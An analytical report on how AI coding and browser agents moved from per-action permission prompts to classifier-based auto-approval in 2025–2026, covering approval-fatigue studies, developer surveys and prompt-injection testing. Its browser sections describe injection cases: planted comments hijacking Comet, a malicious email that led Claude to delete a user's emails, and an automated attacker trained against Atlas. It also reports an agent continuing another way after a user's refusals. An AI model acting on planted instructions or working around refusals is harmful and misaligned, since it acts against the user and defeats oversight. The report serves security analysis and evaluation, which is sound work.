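| OpenCode (open source) | Allows | Asks | None |
| Google's Gemini CLI | Asks before writing | Refuses | Optional |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows | On, with a way out |
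| GitHub Copilot in VS Code | Asks before writing | Refuses | Optional |

The "way out" is an offer to rerun a command outside the sandbox if it fails inside. Cursor had the most permissive file settings and no default filter on shell commands, whereas Claude Code had about 150 filter rules. But Cursor turned its sandbox on by default, while Google and GitHub left users to turn theirs on. Counting prompts would therefore be a poor way to rank these products for safety.

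Codex had also become more permissive since its launch. Its first version asked before every edit by default, while the one in the comparison edited project files without asking and relied on the sandbox to contain shell commands. OpenAI's default thus reduced prompts by sandboxing the agent, while Anthropic's did so by having a second model decide on approvals. Anthropic recommends a sandbox as additional protection in auto mode but does not require one.

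OpenAI has its own reviewing model, called Auto-review. When Michael and Roesner tried Codex in May and June 2026, it asked the user for approval by default and left Auto-review off. Turning Auto-review on applied it to every tool in the session, and users could not keep manual approval for some of them. The researchers criticised vendors for making people choose between constant prompts and an AI reviewer that they could neither inspect nor control. They included Claude Code's auto mode in this criticism, which seems only partly fair, because a Claude Code user can keep auto mode on and still require a prompt before, say, every upload to a shared server. The complaint about transparency is stronger, because most refusals now come without an explanation.

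### Tighter limits, fewer prompts

While permission prompts were disappearing, Anthropic also blocked some actions outright. In auto mode, it introduced "hard denies" for sending code or secrets to outside parties. The classifier blocks these actions even when the user asks for them, so the user must leave auto mode or run the command personally. A downloaded project's settings file also cannot turn on auto mode or skip the checks. Otherwise, someone could unknowingly start an agent with fewer controls than they had chosen.

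Several additions dealt with ordinary accidents. *Claude Code v2.1.182 to v2.1.183 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) described a June release in which auto mode began to block destructive commands in Git, the most common version-control program, and commands that tear down cloud infrastructure. The harness later began to check for unsaved work before running a command that might discard it, and to pass the result to the classifier. Earlier in June, according to Anthropic's release notes (2026), Claude Code had started to ask before writing files that can run code, even for users who had chosen to accept edits automatically.

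One default moved the other way with little warning. On 1 July 2026 Anthropic released a version of Claude Code that let the agent continue if the user didn't answer its request for direction within 60 seconds. Alders (2026), in *Claude Code*, called this a "misfeature" and complained that it was documented only afterwards. Later in July the company made the timer optional, according to the release notes in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200*. The same release renamed the mode that asks for approval from "default" to "Manual", about six weeks before that mode stopped being the default for most plans.

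The table shows how closely the two kinds of change followed each other in Claude Code.

| 2026 | Fewer interruptions | Tighter limits |
|---|---|---|
| March | Auto mode in preview | Broad allow rules suspended in auto mode |
| June | Auto mode available on other companies' cloud platforms, if users opt in | Prompts before writing files that can run code; blocks on destructive Git and infrastructure commands |
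| July | 60-second timer on questions to the user; auto mode available to everyone | Timer off by default |
| August | Auto mode the default on Pro, Max and Team | Hard denies announced with the new default |
| September | Auto mode the default regardless of plan | Sandbox can open network access for one command at a time |
| October | Auto mode announced as the default in most Claude apps | Optional ban on edits outside the working folders |
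| November | Optional setting to refuse actions instead of prompting | The same setting |

The November entry appears on both sides because it removes prompts by making the controls stricter. Anthropic explains that with this setting, the harness refuses any action that would have needed a prompt, and the agent continues with the rest of the task. This suits users who want to leave an agent unattended without giving it more freedom. The September change is similar. In a sandboxed auto mode session, the classifier reviews each command together with the websites it needs, and the sandbox opens those sites for that command only.

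Anthropic loosened some limits. At the start of July, auto mode blocked every direct upload to a project's main branch, the version that other developers build on. Over the summer, the company relaxed this rule until the agent could upload to almost any branch of the project it was working in, subject to checks on the content. Claude Code had also asked for confirmation before running a command that would delete the user's home directory or the whole disk, even for users who had turned off all other checks. By December, these users could turn off this prompt too.

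## Do developers trust agents more, or have they stopped reading the prompts?

The longer people use Claude Code, the more often they let it act without approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced users in February, when manual approval was still the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 used it in over 40%.

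Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic counted interruptions per turn, which is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

Anthropic considers the two trends compatible because new users who approve each action in advance have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The company took the rise in interruptions as a sign of "some form of active monitoring" and advised policymakers against requiring a person to approve every action. On this reading, people supervise agents differently, but not less. Another explanation is that they got tired of the prompts, stopped reading them and eventually switched them off.

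### Who interrupts an agent, and why

The February figures for auto-approve and interruptions cover people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. The study came out five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing than others to use auto-approve from the start. If so, the auto-approve rate would rise with experience even if no individual had changed their habits.

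Anthropic described the shift as gradual and thought it suggested "a steady accumulation of trust", but it also offered another explanation. Claude Code started everyone on manual approval, so people who had always wanted fewer prompts would be counted first as new users on that setting and later as experienced users on a looser one. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks that need more human input.

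The reasons for interrupting matter more here than the rate. Anthropic's researchers could not read the sessions for privacy reasons, so they had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of them, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Less often, the user had already got enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their mind about the task. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but most of these reasons concern getting the work done. An interruption shows that the user was watching at that moment, though they may have been watching for bad code rather than for danger.

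Interrupting an agent also works better against some problems than others. A developer who sees an agent rewriting the wrong part of a program can stop it after two files, but a command that deletes a directory may finish before anyone has read it. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions taken through its public API, which other companies use to build on Claude, were irreversible. Stepping in late may therefore be good enough for nearly everything an agent does but still fail for the few actions where supervision matters most.

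The same API data count somewhat against Anthropic's reading. People were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Both numbers are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. This explains why oversight decreases on complex tasks, but does not show that the remaining oversight is enough.

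Some people were also leaving the agent alone for longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. Because the long turns lengthened smoothly, without jumping at each new model release, Anthropic concluded that better models could not be the only cause. It suggested growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements as other causes. The rise would also be smooth if people simply got used to leaving the agent alone. After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter while the number of users doubled, so the trend depended partly on who was using the product.

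Data from Anthropic's staff provide the best evidence that people were responding to better performance. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and Anthropic's employees are not typical customers.

By June 2026, 62% of users had skipped the checks or clicked "don't ask again" at least once. That figure is better evidence of how many people had ever found the prompts annoying than of how many had stopped worrying.

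### What a 97% approval rate means

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a 97% approval rate and took it as a sign that many users were approving prompts by reflex. That may be true, but the approval rate alone isn't enough to establish it.

Suppose that one prompt in every 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would refuse that one and approve the other 999, for an approval rate of 99.9%. Someone who approved everything without looking would have a rate of 100%. It is therefore almost impossible to tell from approval rates whether a reviewer is catching every dangerous prompt or none of them. The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, but any low rate leads to the same problem.

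Real users approved 97% of prompts, refusing 30 in every 1,000. In the example, at least 29 of those 30 refusals would block harmless actions. People presumably refuse such actions because the agent is approaching the task the wrong way, or because they want to do something themselves. So some users were reading some prompts, but their refusals don't show whether they would have noticed the dangerous one. The rise in approvals from 93% earlier in the year is just as hard to interpret, since the agents may have proposed better actions or the users may have paid less attention.

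Anthropic compared permission prompts with another dialog, in which the agent presents a plan for the whole task before starting. Users rejected 39% of plans, so they object much more often when the decision is one they care about and can easily judge. The comparison is imperfect because a plan also contains more to disagree with. A developer might reject a perfectly safe plan over a design choice, but rarely has a reason to object to running the tests.

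### Would people notice a dangerous command?

To test whether people catch dangerous permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

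The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

At the invented rate of one dangerous prompt in 1,000, a developer who answers 100 prompts a day would see about 25 dangerous ones in a working year. With the testers' level of attention, the developer would approve 21 or 22 of them, while auto mode would allow about three. Not all would end in disaster, since a dangerous command may not affect anything valuable. But the developer's approval rate would be about 99.9% or higher whether they caught the dangerous prompts or approved them, and the difference would not be noticeable on an ordinary day.

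A person and auto mode together would have stopped barely more dangerous commands than auto mode alone. Auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. The two together would have stopped 943, or just under 90%. This undermines the idea that a person will notice what the machine misses, at least when the person has as little at stake as these testers did.

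The experiment's main weakness is that the testers had little at stake. They were paid to get through a coding task and were not working on their own code, so they would have lost nothing if a folder had been deleted. A developer with a year's work in the project would probably look harder at a command that could erase it. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic also commissioned the study and used it to justify changing a default from which it benefits. An independent replication would therefore be useful, though the gap between 14% and 89% is too large for a modest bias to explain.

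The experiment also didn't measure how often reviewers refused safe commands, so a reviewer that refused everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. Other figures suggest that automatic reviewers don't block indiscriminately. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions in auto mode included a refusal. Cursor reports that its own reviewing model blocks around 4% of the actions it examines and that about 7% of chats in that mode lead to an interruption for the user. Neither company's figures separate correct refusals from false alarms.

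There is also some evidence from people working on their own projects, where they had something to lose. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, that the user had not explicitly requested. This was a higher rate than the 2.4% in auto mode. However, developers chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

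### Tired, or never able to tell?

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate stayed flat. This is the clearest evidence of approval fatigue so far, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along.

Fatigue doesn't explain most of the failure, however, because the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early on, before they had seen many prompts. Some testers may have brought the habit of clicking "yes" from their everyday work. Others may have read the command without realising what it would do, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could matter.

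Researchers found similar problems with older kinds of permission request. People tend to pay less attention to a security warning the more often they see it, an effect known as habituation. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026) reviews this research along with studies of Android permission requests, which ask users to give apps access to things like contacts or location. The Android studies found that people paid limited attention to the requests and often did not understand them. Studies of browser warnings found that design makes a difference, so inattention is partly a result of how the warning is designed.

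Showing fewer prompts should help people who have become habituated to them, because each prompt becomes more unusual, but it would do little for someone who does not know what a command does. A coding agent's prompts are harder to understand than a phone's. An Android app asks for access to the camera, which most people can picture, while an agent may ask to run a shell command it has just written. The developer has to work out what the command will do and whether it fits the task.

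Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested another remedy, letting people make their decisions in advance. In the study, 113 Americans who did not work in software each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as answering email and getting to the airport. Eleven actions were part of the assigned task. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass, reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling. Every prompt described the action in plain language.

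Yan compared three arrangements. One group approved or refused all 18 actions. For a second group, a model handled eight harmless actions automatically and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

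The group that wrote rules blocked only about 40% of the overreach, compared with 60% for the group that approved everything by hand and 54% for the group with the model. After statistical adjustment, the gap between the rule-writers and the manual group was 20 percentage points. The gap with the model group was smaller and was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

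The rules protected people so poorly because participants rarely used them to decide in advance what the agent could do. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until a prompt appeared, and then they approved most of the prompts. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants explicitly approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

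Fatigue alone does not explain this result well. The rule-writers saw about 11 prompts on average and approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, while the manual group saw 18 and approved 40%. Part of the difference comes from selection, because participants who had chosen "never" for a category did not see its prompts, which left the more permissive people to answer them. Selection cannot explain the whole gap, since Yan counted automatic refusals as blocked actions too. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already been careful. The group with the model also saw fewer prompts than the manual group and was no better at blocking overreach.

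The study's 11-minute sessions were too short to produce the weariness of a working week, and participants knew that no real money or messages were involved. Yan also added later recruits only to the group that wrote rules, so the assignment was not fully random. Some of the overreach was also the kind many travellers would appreciate, such as an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 88% of the manual group approved. Approving that call does not show inattention in the way that approving a destructive shell command does.

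Even so, ordinary people who saw plain descriptions refused 60% of the overreach, while professional testers who saw commands refused 14% of the dangerous ones. The tasks were too different for a strict comparison, but the results fit the idea that people do better when a prompt describes what will happen. All three of Yan's groups reported a high sense of control, including the group that blocked the least, so people's confidence in their supervision is a poor guide to how well it works.

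### What developers say about their own attention

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. The researchers think the real share is probably higher, since people may not notice or admit it.

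When asked about their attention in general, 70% of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read the requests carefully. Some 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. The respondents came from the researchers' contacts and from online groups interested in AI agents, so these shares do not describe developers as a whole. If anything, people who volunteer for a survey about permissions probably think about them more than most developers do.

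The interviews show how hard it can be to tell trust from fatigue. One developer had worried "quite a bit" about permissions at first, but the agent kept asking for similar things, and "after that, I stopped caring". This could be reasonable learning, because a hundred harmless requests are some evidence that the next similar one will be harmless. It could also be habituation, in which case the developer will not notice when a request is different. It is unclear from the developer's account which it was, and the developer may not have known either.

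Some of the answers point to trust. In the survey, 57% were more willing to grant a permission when experience or reputation had led them to trust the tool or its vendor, and 32% watched an agent less closely after it had proved reliable. Other answers point to impatience or time pressure. One interviewee complained that prompts defeated the purpose of working faster because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, planned to read nothing and test the result at the end. Because users may click "approve" out of confidence, exhaustion or haste, Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approval as a preference, for instance by training a system to approve whatever the user has approved before.

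Refusing a request may also achieve less than a user expects. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach still respected the refusals. An agent often should look for another way, but a person who has seen this happen has less reason to take the next prompt seriously.

The survey also gives Anthropic's reading some support. Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary. About half set limits in advance, and about half checked the finished result. But 40% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. Many respondents did more than one of these things, presumably depending on the task. Seventy percent said they paid more attention when the work was important or risky.

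### Has stated trust gone up?

Much larger surveys measure something slightly different. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has asked developers about AI tools every year since 2023. In 2024 and 2025 it asked how much they trusted "the accuracy of the output from AI tools as part of your development workflow". A developer can trust an agent to write correct code and still fear that it will delete the wrong folder, or doubt its code without having that fear.

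The table combines answers from Stack Overflow's *Hype or not?* (2023), *2024 Developer Survey* (2024) and *Developer Survey 2025* (2025). The neutral and distrusting shares for 2023 come from Wright (2023), in *Developers*. Stack Overflow did not display a neutral answer for 2025, so the table's neutral figure for that year is the share left after the other answers.

| Year | Trust accuracy | Neutral | Distrust accuracy | Already use AI tools |
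|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 42% | 31% | 27% | 44% |
| 2024 | 43% | 27% | 30% | 62% |
| 2025 | 33% | 22% | 46% | 79% |

On these numbers, developers' trust in AI tools fell just as use became nearly universal, which would be a striking result. Stack Overflow announced the fall in the title of its press release, *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025).

Part of the fall, and possibly most of it, may come from a change in who answered. In 2024, 60,907 people told Stack Overflow whether they used AI tools, but only 37,302 answered the question about trust, which is close to the number who already used them. In 2025, 33,662 people answered the question about use and 33,244 answered the one about trust, so nearly everyone was included, even the 16% who neither used AI tools nor planned to. If none of the non-users trusted the tools, trust among users was about 42%,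 almost the same as the year before. That is an extreme assumption, and there was probably some real decline, but it could have been much smaller than ten points.

Stack Overflow's 2025 and 2026 trust figures are not comparable, because the company changed both the question and the possible answers. *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reported that more than 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". The new question asked how much people trusted "the output from AI tools or AI agents as part of your workflow". Stack Overflow had removed the word "accuracy" and added agents, and four of the six possible answers expressed some kind of trust.

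The largest group, 48%, trusted AI when they could easily verify the output. Another 16% trusted it only for low-risk tasks, and 16% trusted it for many tasks but not for important decisions. Someone who "somewhat distrusted" AI in 2025 could have chosen any of these three answers without changing their mind. Only 7% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions, and 12% did not trust it for most work.

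A separate question about general attitudes changed less and is easier to compare. The share of respondents who viewed AI tools favourably was 60% in 2025 and 62% in 2026. The share with a very favourable view rose from 23% to 32%, but the share with an unfavourable view stayed at about a fifth, so there is little sign that sceptics changed their minds.

Use grew much faster than that. Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) reported that 31% of respondents used AI agents in 2025 and 59% did in a smaller survey in April 2026. Developers may have adopted agents because they were useful, because employers wanted them or because colleagues had them, and they could do so for any of these reasons without thinking agents are safe. In the 2025 survey, 81% of respondents were concerned about the security and privacy of data when using agents. That was the closest Stack Overflow came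 to asking about system access.

Developers were still holding back from using AI in production. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those developing with AI used it to write code in areas they knew well, but only 20% used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot production systems. This looks more like a judgment about risk than general weariness, since a mistake in production can reach customers within seconds, while one in familiar code is easy to find and undo. Company rules may account for some of the difference.

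### Weighing supervision against fatigue

If experienced users now supervise agents better, they should be stopping dangerous actions that they would once have refused at a prompt. Anthropic measured how often they interrupted, not how much harm they prevented. A direct test would plant dangerous commands in sessions that run without prompts and record how often users step in before the damage is done. Until someone runs that test, the rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% shows that experienced users have not stopped supervising, but not that they are good at catching dangerous actions.

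The evidence for inattention is more direct than the evidence for trust, at least for single commands. Testers missed most of the planted commands and missed more as they saw more prompts, and a third of surveyed developers said they had grown less careful. But the testers did poorly from the start, which suggests that many people could not use the prompts well even when fresh. Those people lost very little protection by switching to auto-approve, and they didn't need any particular trust in the agent to do it.

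The same developer can both trust agents more and have stopped reading the prompts. Watching a long task and stepping in when it drifts is a reasonable way to catch an agent that is building the wrong thing, because the error takes minutes to develop and the developer knows what the result should look like, but it is a poor way to catch one bad command among hundreds. The growth of auto-approve is therefore weak evidence that developers now see agents as less dangerous, and the limits they say they would keep suggest that many do not. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never let it run commands with full administrator rights. A developer who wants those limits but starts a session with auto-approve on is relying on the model to stay within them or on a sandbox to enforce them.

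## How did attitudes to agents in the browser change?

A coding agent can work in a sandbox that blocks its access to most of a laptop. A browser agent is harder to confine because many of its tasks, such as answering email or filing expenses, require access to the user's accounts. A stranger who hijacks the agent through a web page or message can therefore act with the user's authority.

Browsers normally stop one website from reading what another displays, so a malicious page in one tab cannot see the bank balance in the next. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Kaul Sahib of the browser company Brave pointed out that this rule does not stop a hijacked agent, which can read one tab and type into another just as the user can. An attacker may be able to hijack the agent with just a comment on someone else's website. When Greshake and colleagues planted text for Bing Chat in 2023, the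 user still had to be persuaded to follow a link, but a browser agent can follow the link itself.

Vendors knew about this danger when they released browser agents in 2025, and most warned users about it. By late 2026, vendors had given the agents more freedom, while some banks had started to block them.

### Comet and the first disclosures

The AI search company Perplexity released its browser, Comet, in July 2025. Tom's Hardware was suspicious of its promise of "enterprise-grade security". Perplexity had hired a security firm to test the browser before launch, and the testers found four prompt injection techniques that could extract private information from a user's Gmail, according to Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026).

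Brave reported another flaw to Perplexity on 25 July. When a user asked for a summary of a page, Comet gave the model part of the page without separating it from the user's request, so the agent could mistake the page's text for instructions. In Brave's demonstration, a planted comment let an attacker take over the user's Perplexity account, and the user only had to ask for a summary. Perplexity issued an incomplete fix within two days, and by 13 August the flaw appeared to be fixed. Brave published its findings a week later, then discovered that Comet was still vulnerable to this kind of attack.

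Brave was building an agent for its own browser, so it had a commercial interest in criticising Comet. But Perplexity acknowledged the flaw, and PPC Land reported that several research groups found serious vulnerabilities in Comet between August and October.

The flaw also exposed a problem with Comet's defaults, which let the agent open a user's email even when the user only wanted a summary of a web discussion. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib recommended separating agentic browsing from ordinary browsing, so that nobody could start it by accident, and having the agent ask the user for confirmation immediately before sending an email. Kaul Sahib later wrote in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI had adopted several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas.

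Others doubted that better design would be enough. In October 2025, Willison wrote that he remained "deeply skeptical of the browser agents category as a whole", partly because such demonstrations were easy to carry out.

### Claude in Chrome, from pilot to auto-approve

Anthropic started more cautiously, offering a Chrome extension to 1,000 subscribers in August 2025 (*Piloting Claude in Chrome*, 2025). Users controlled which sites Claude could access, and Claude asked before publishing, making purchases or sharing personal data. Users could turn on an experimental autonomous mode that required fewer confirmations but kept some safeguards for the most sensitive actions. Anthropic blocked Claude from financial services, adult content and pirated content, and advised users to keep it away from legal and medical sites.

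Anthropic published the results of its own attacks on the extension in autonomous mode, which used 123 test cases covering 29 scenarios. Without the new safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one, a malicious email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. With the safeguards on, the success rate fell to 11.2%, which Willison (2025) called "a catastrophic failure rate". Pilot users who kept the normal confirmations and read them had an extra chance to stop an attack.

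These rates are the share of planted attacks that worked, not the share of browsing sessions that went wrong. Most pages contain no attack, so the risk in an ordinary session is much lower than 11.2%. But an attacker can target many people at once. If a planted email reached 10,000 agents, an 11.2% success rate would mean about 1,120 hijacked agents, and a 1% rate would still mean 100. Because many of those agents run the same model, a particular attack might fail on almost all of them or work on a large share.

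Anthropic opened the extension to all subscribers on its Max plan in November 2025 and to its other paid plans in December. Its next test used an automated attacker that combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment. About 1% of attacks succeeded against the new model, Claude Opus 4.5, with improved safeguards. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* described this as a "meaningful risk" and added that "no browser agent is immune to prompt injection".

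In 2026 Anthropic moved the extension from testing to general release and made auto-approve the default. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, a classifier now approves or blocks actions, as in Claude Code's auto mode. Users can go back to approving actions themselves. On some websites, Claude still needs the user's approval for every action, according to Anthropic's permissions guide.

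By then, no attack in the original test succeeded against the newest models, even without the extra safeguards, so Anthropic retired the test. The replacement uses stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. The safeguards in the new test include probes, which scan web content for planted instructions before Claude acts on it, and, for newer models, the action classifier.

| Published | Attacks used | Model | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
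|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 cases, 29 scenarios | Pilot version | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| August 2025 | Four browser-specific types | Pilot version | 35.7% | 0% |
| November 2025 | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 | Not stated | About 1% |
| Mid-2026 | Combination of known techniques | Opus 4.8 | Not stated | Under 0.08% |
| General release, 2026 | Stronger attacks from professionals | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% (probes only) |
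| General release, 2026 | Stronger attacks from professionals | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |
| General release, 2026 | Stronger attacks from professionals | Fable 5 | Not stated | 0.3% |

The results for Opus 4.5 show how much these rates depend on the attacks. In November 2025, about 1% of attacks succeeded. In the later test, 16.7% succeeded against the same model with the strongest safeguards available that November. The tests differed in other ways, but the most likely explanation is that the professionals' attacks were better. Anyone who relied on the 1% figure was probably less safe from a skilled attacker than they thought. Anthropic calls prompt injection "a moving target", and the 0% for Opus 5 could look just as optimistic once attackers improve again.

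Results on the harder test still improved. The attack success rate without safeguards fell from 17.6% for Opus 4.5 to 3.8% for Opus 5, and the probes and classifier together stopped the remaining attacks. Anthropic said the few attacks that worked against Fable 5 were all in low-severity scenarios. In August 2025 the company had said it wanted success rates "much closer to zero" before a wider release. It opened the extension to all paying users before reaching 0%, but it had these results when it stopped asking for approval of each action by default.

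### Atlas and its replacements

OpenAI released its browser, ChatGPT Atlas, for Mac users worldwide on 21 October 2025, with agent mode as a preview for some paying customers. Earlier that year, Operator had made users type their passwords themselves. Atlas prompted them to import saved passwords from their old browser, and the agent could work on sites where they were already logged in.

OpenAI also barred the agent from running code in the browser, downloading files, installing extensions or accessing other programs on the computer, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025). The agent paused on sensitive sites, such as those of banks, to make sure the user was watching. Users could also run it logged out of their accounts.

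OpenAI's warnings about its Atlas browser were unusually direct for a product launch. The company wrote that its safeguards "will not stop every attack". A notice in the browser warned users that attackers might reach their data or act as them on logged-in sites, as quoted in Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025). OpenAI also advised users to monitor the agent, but Altman promoted its convenience, saying of agent mode, "You can watch it or you don't have to", according to Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025).

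Fortune (2025) reported that security researchers soon showed that a few words hidden in an online document could manipulate the agent. In December, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection would probably never be fully solved and described how it was looking for new attacks. It had trained a model to attack the agent by trial and error. The attacking model could test a planted instruction in a simulator, see how the agent reasoned and responded, and revise the instruction before using it. It found attacks that led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps, including strategies that human testers had missed. OpenAI used these attacks to train a more resistant agent, which it released to all Atlas users. It did not publish the attacks' success rate before or after the change, so outsiders could not tell how much safer the agent had become.

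OpenAI shut Atlas down on 9 August 2026, less than ten months after launch. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, described the shutdown as a reorganisation, not a retreat from browser agents. OpenAI moved agentic browsing into the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. Its article *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* lists account logins and downloads, which the Atlas agent could not perform at launch, among the features that make the desktop app better suited to agents.

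OpenAI also introduced a browser that runs on its own servers. At first, this cloud browser worked only on public pages, and a task stopped if the site required a login or payment, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. OpenAI added logins within weeks. According to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, from August 2026, a second model checks the sign-in request for signs of phishing, and the user then enters the password in a form that the agent cannot see. The cloud browser keeps the user logged in unless they clear its data, much as Operator did.

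Anthropic had made auto-approve the default in Chrome, but OpenAI did not do so for its cloud browser. The browser asks before using each new site, and the setting that allows every site carries the note "This is not recommended", Notebookcheck reported. Users must confirm bookings and payments separately. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* describes a similar default for coding agents that use a person's own logged-in browser. There, OpenAI labels the option to allow every site "Elevated Risk", and the agent must ask each time before it views the browsing history.

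### From blocking to managing

In December 2025 the advisory firm Gartner told companies' security chiefs to block all AI browsers "in the foreseeable future", as quoted in Thurrott's *Gartner*. Its reasons included prompt injection and data leaks that can happen without an attacker. Gartner warned that the AI sidebar, which answers questions about the page a person is viewing, often sends open tabs and browsing history to the vendor's servers.

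Gartner's advice was less absolute than the headlines. Briefly's *Block all AI browsers for the foreseeable future* reproduces a news report in which Gartner suggested that companies assess the AI service behind a browser and, if they approve it, train employees to use it carefully. In Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025), a critic called a blanket ban futile because the technology had already spread throughout businesses.

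The same month, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published guidance on prompt injection that didn't call for a ban. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, one of the NCSC's technical directors, compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters database commands where a website expects ordinary data. Developers can prevent SQL injection by marking which part of a query is data, because the database will then never execute that part. A language model doesn't separate data from instructions in this way, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

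David C therefore advised developers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit the damage with controls that do not depend on a language model. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. David C also recommended that a model have only the powers of the person whose text it reads, a rule taken from an online exchange between Willison and another programmer, Baibhav Bista. If applied strictly, this rule would stop an agent that had just read a stranger's email from sending messages from the user's account. That would prevent much of the harm, but it would also rule out many of the tasks that people want a browser agent to do.

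By this standard, the original ban on logins in OpenAI's cloud browser was a strong protection, because no text on a web page could make the agent use an account it couldn't log in to. Anthropic's probes and classifier let the agent do more, but they can't guarantee protection, because they are models themselves and an attacker may find wording that gets past them.

Despite Gartner's advice, more than 40% of enterprise users had installed AI browser tools by September 2026, according to research by the security company Akamai reported in *Akamai warns of blind spots in workplace agentic AI* (Mitchell, 2026). That category is broader than agents, and Akamai has products to sell. The figure also does not show how many companies banned these tools or enforced a ban, because employees may install tools that their employer forbids.

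The available products suggest that many employers preferred supervising agents to banning them. Anthropic lets administrators restrict Claude in Chrome to approved sites. In August, Tarre (2026) reported in *Google adds security controls for AI agents in Chrome* that Google had announced controls to curb data leaks and unauthorised actions by agents. By October, security companies were making a major push in response to the growing use of agents, according to Alspach (2026) in *10 Browser Security Vendors Making Moves In 2026*. Google and the security companies would have had less reason to invest in these controls if their customers had blocked agents.

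The risk remained. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT Atlas Shuts Down Aug. 9* mentioned recent research in which malicious web content tricked browser agents into exposing login details. It advised companies to give agents access only to the accounts and pages needed for each task.

JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab went further and began to block agents from customer accounts, citing security, according to Neely's (2026) summary of reporting by The Verge, *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*. Not every company blocks agents for security reasons, since Yelp admits those that pay for its data. If a bank's block works, it protects even customers who have never changed a setting or read a warning.

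### Releasing a product with a warning

OpenAI and Anthropic were arguably being honest when they released agents they said attackers could hijack. Anthropic could have kept its 11.2% figure private, which would have left critics with much less evidence. It also argued that internal tests could not reproduce the range of sites people visit and requests they make, so it needed a small group of real users to find the remaining weaknesses. Perplexity's promise of "enterprise-grade security" gave Comet's users less reason to be careful, although the company's own auditors had found ways to extract users' email.

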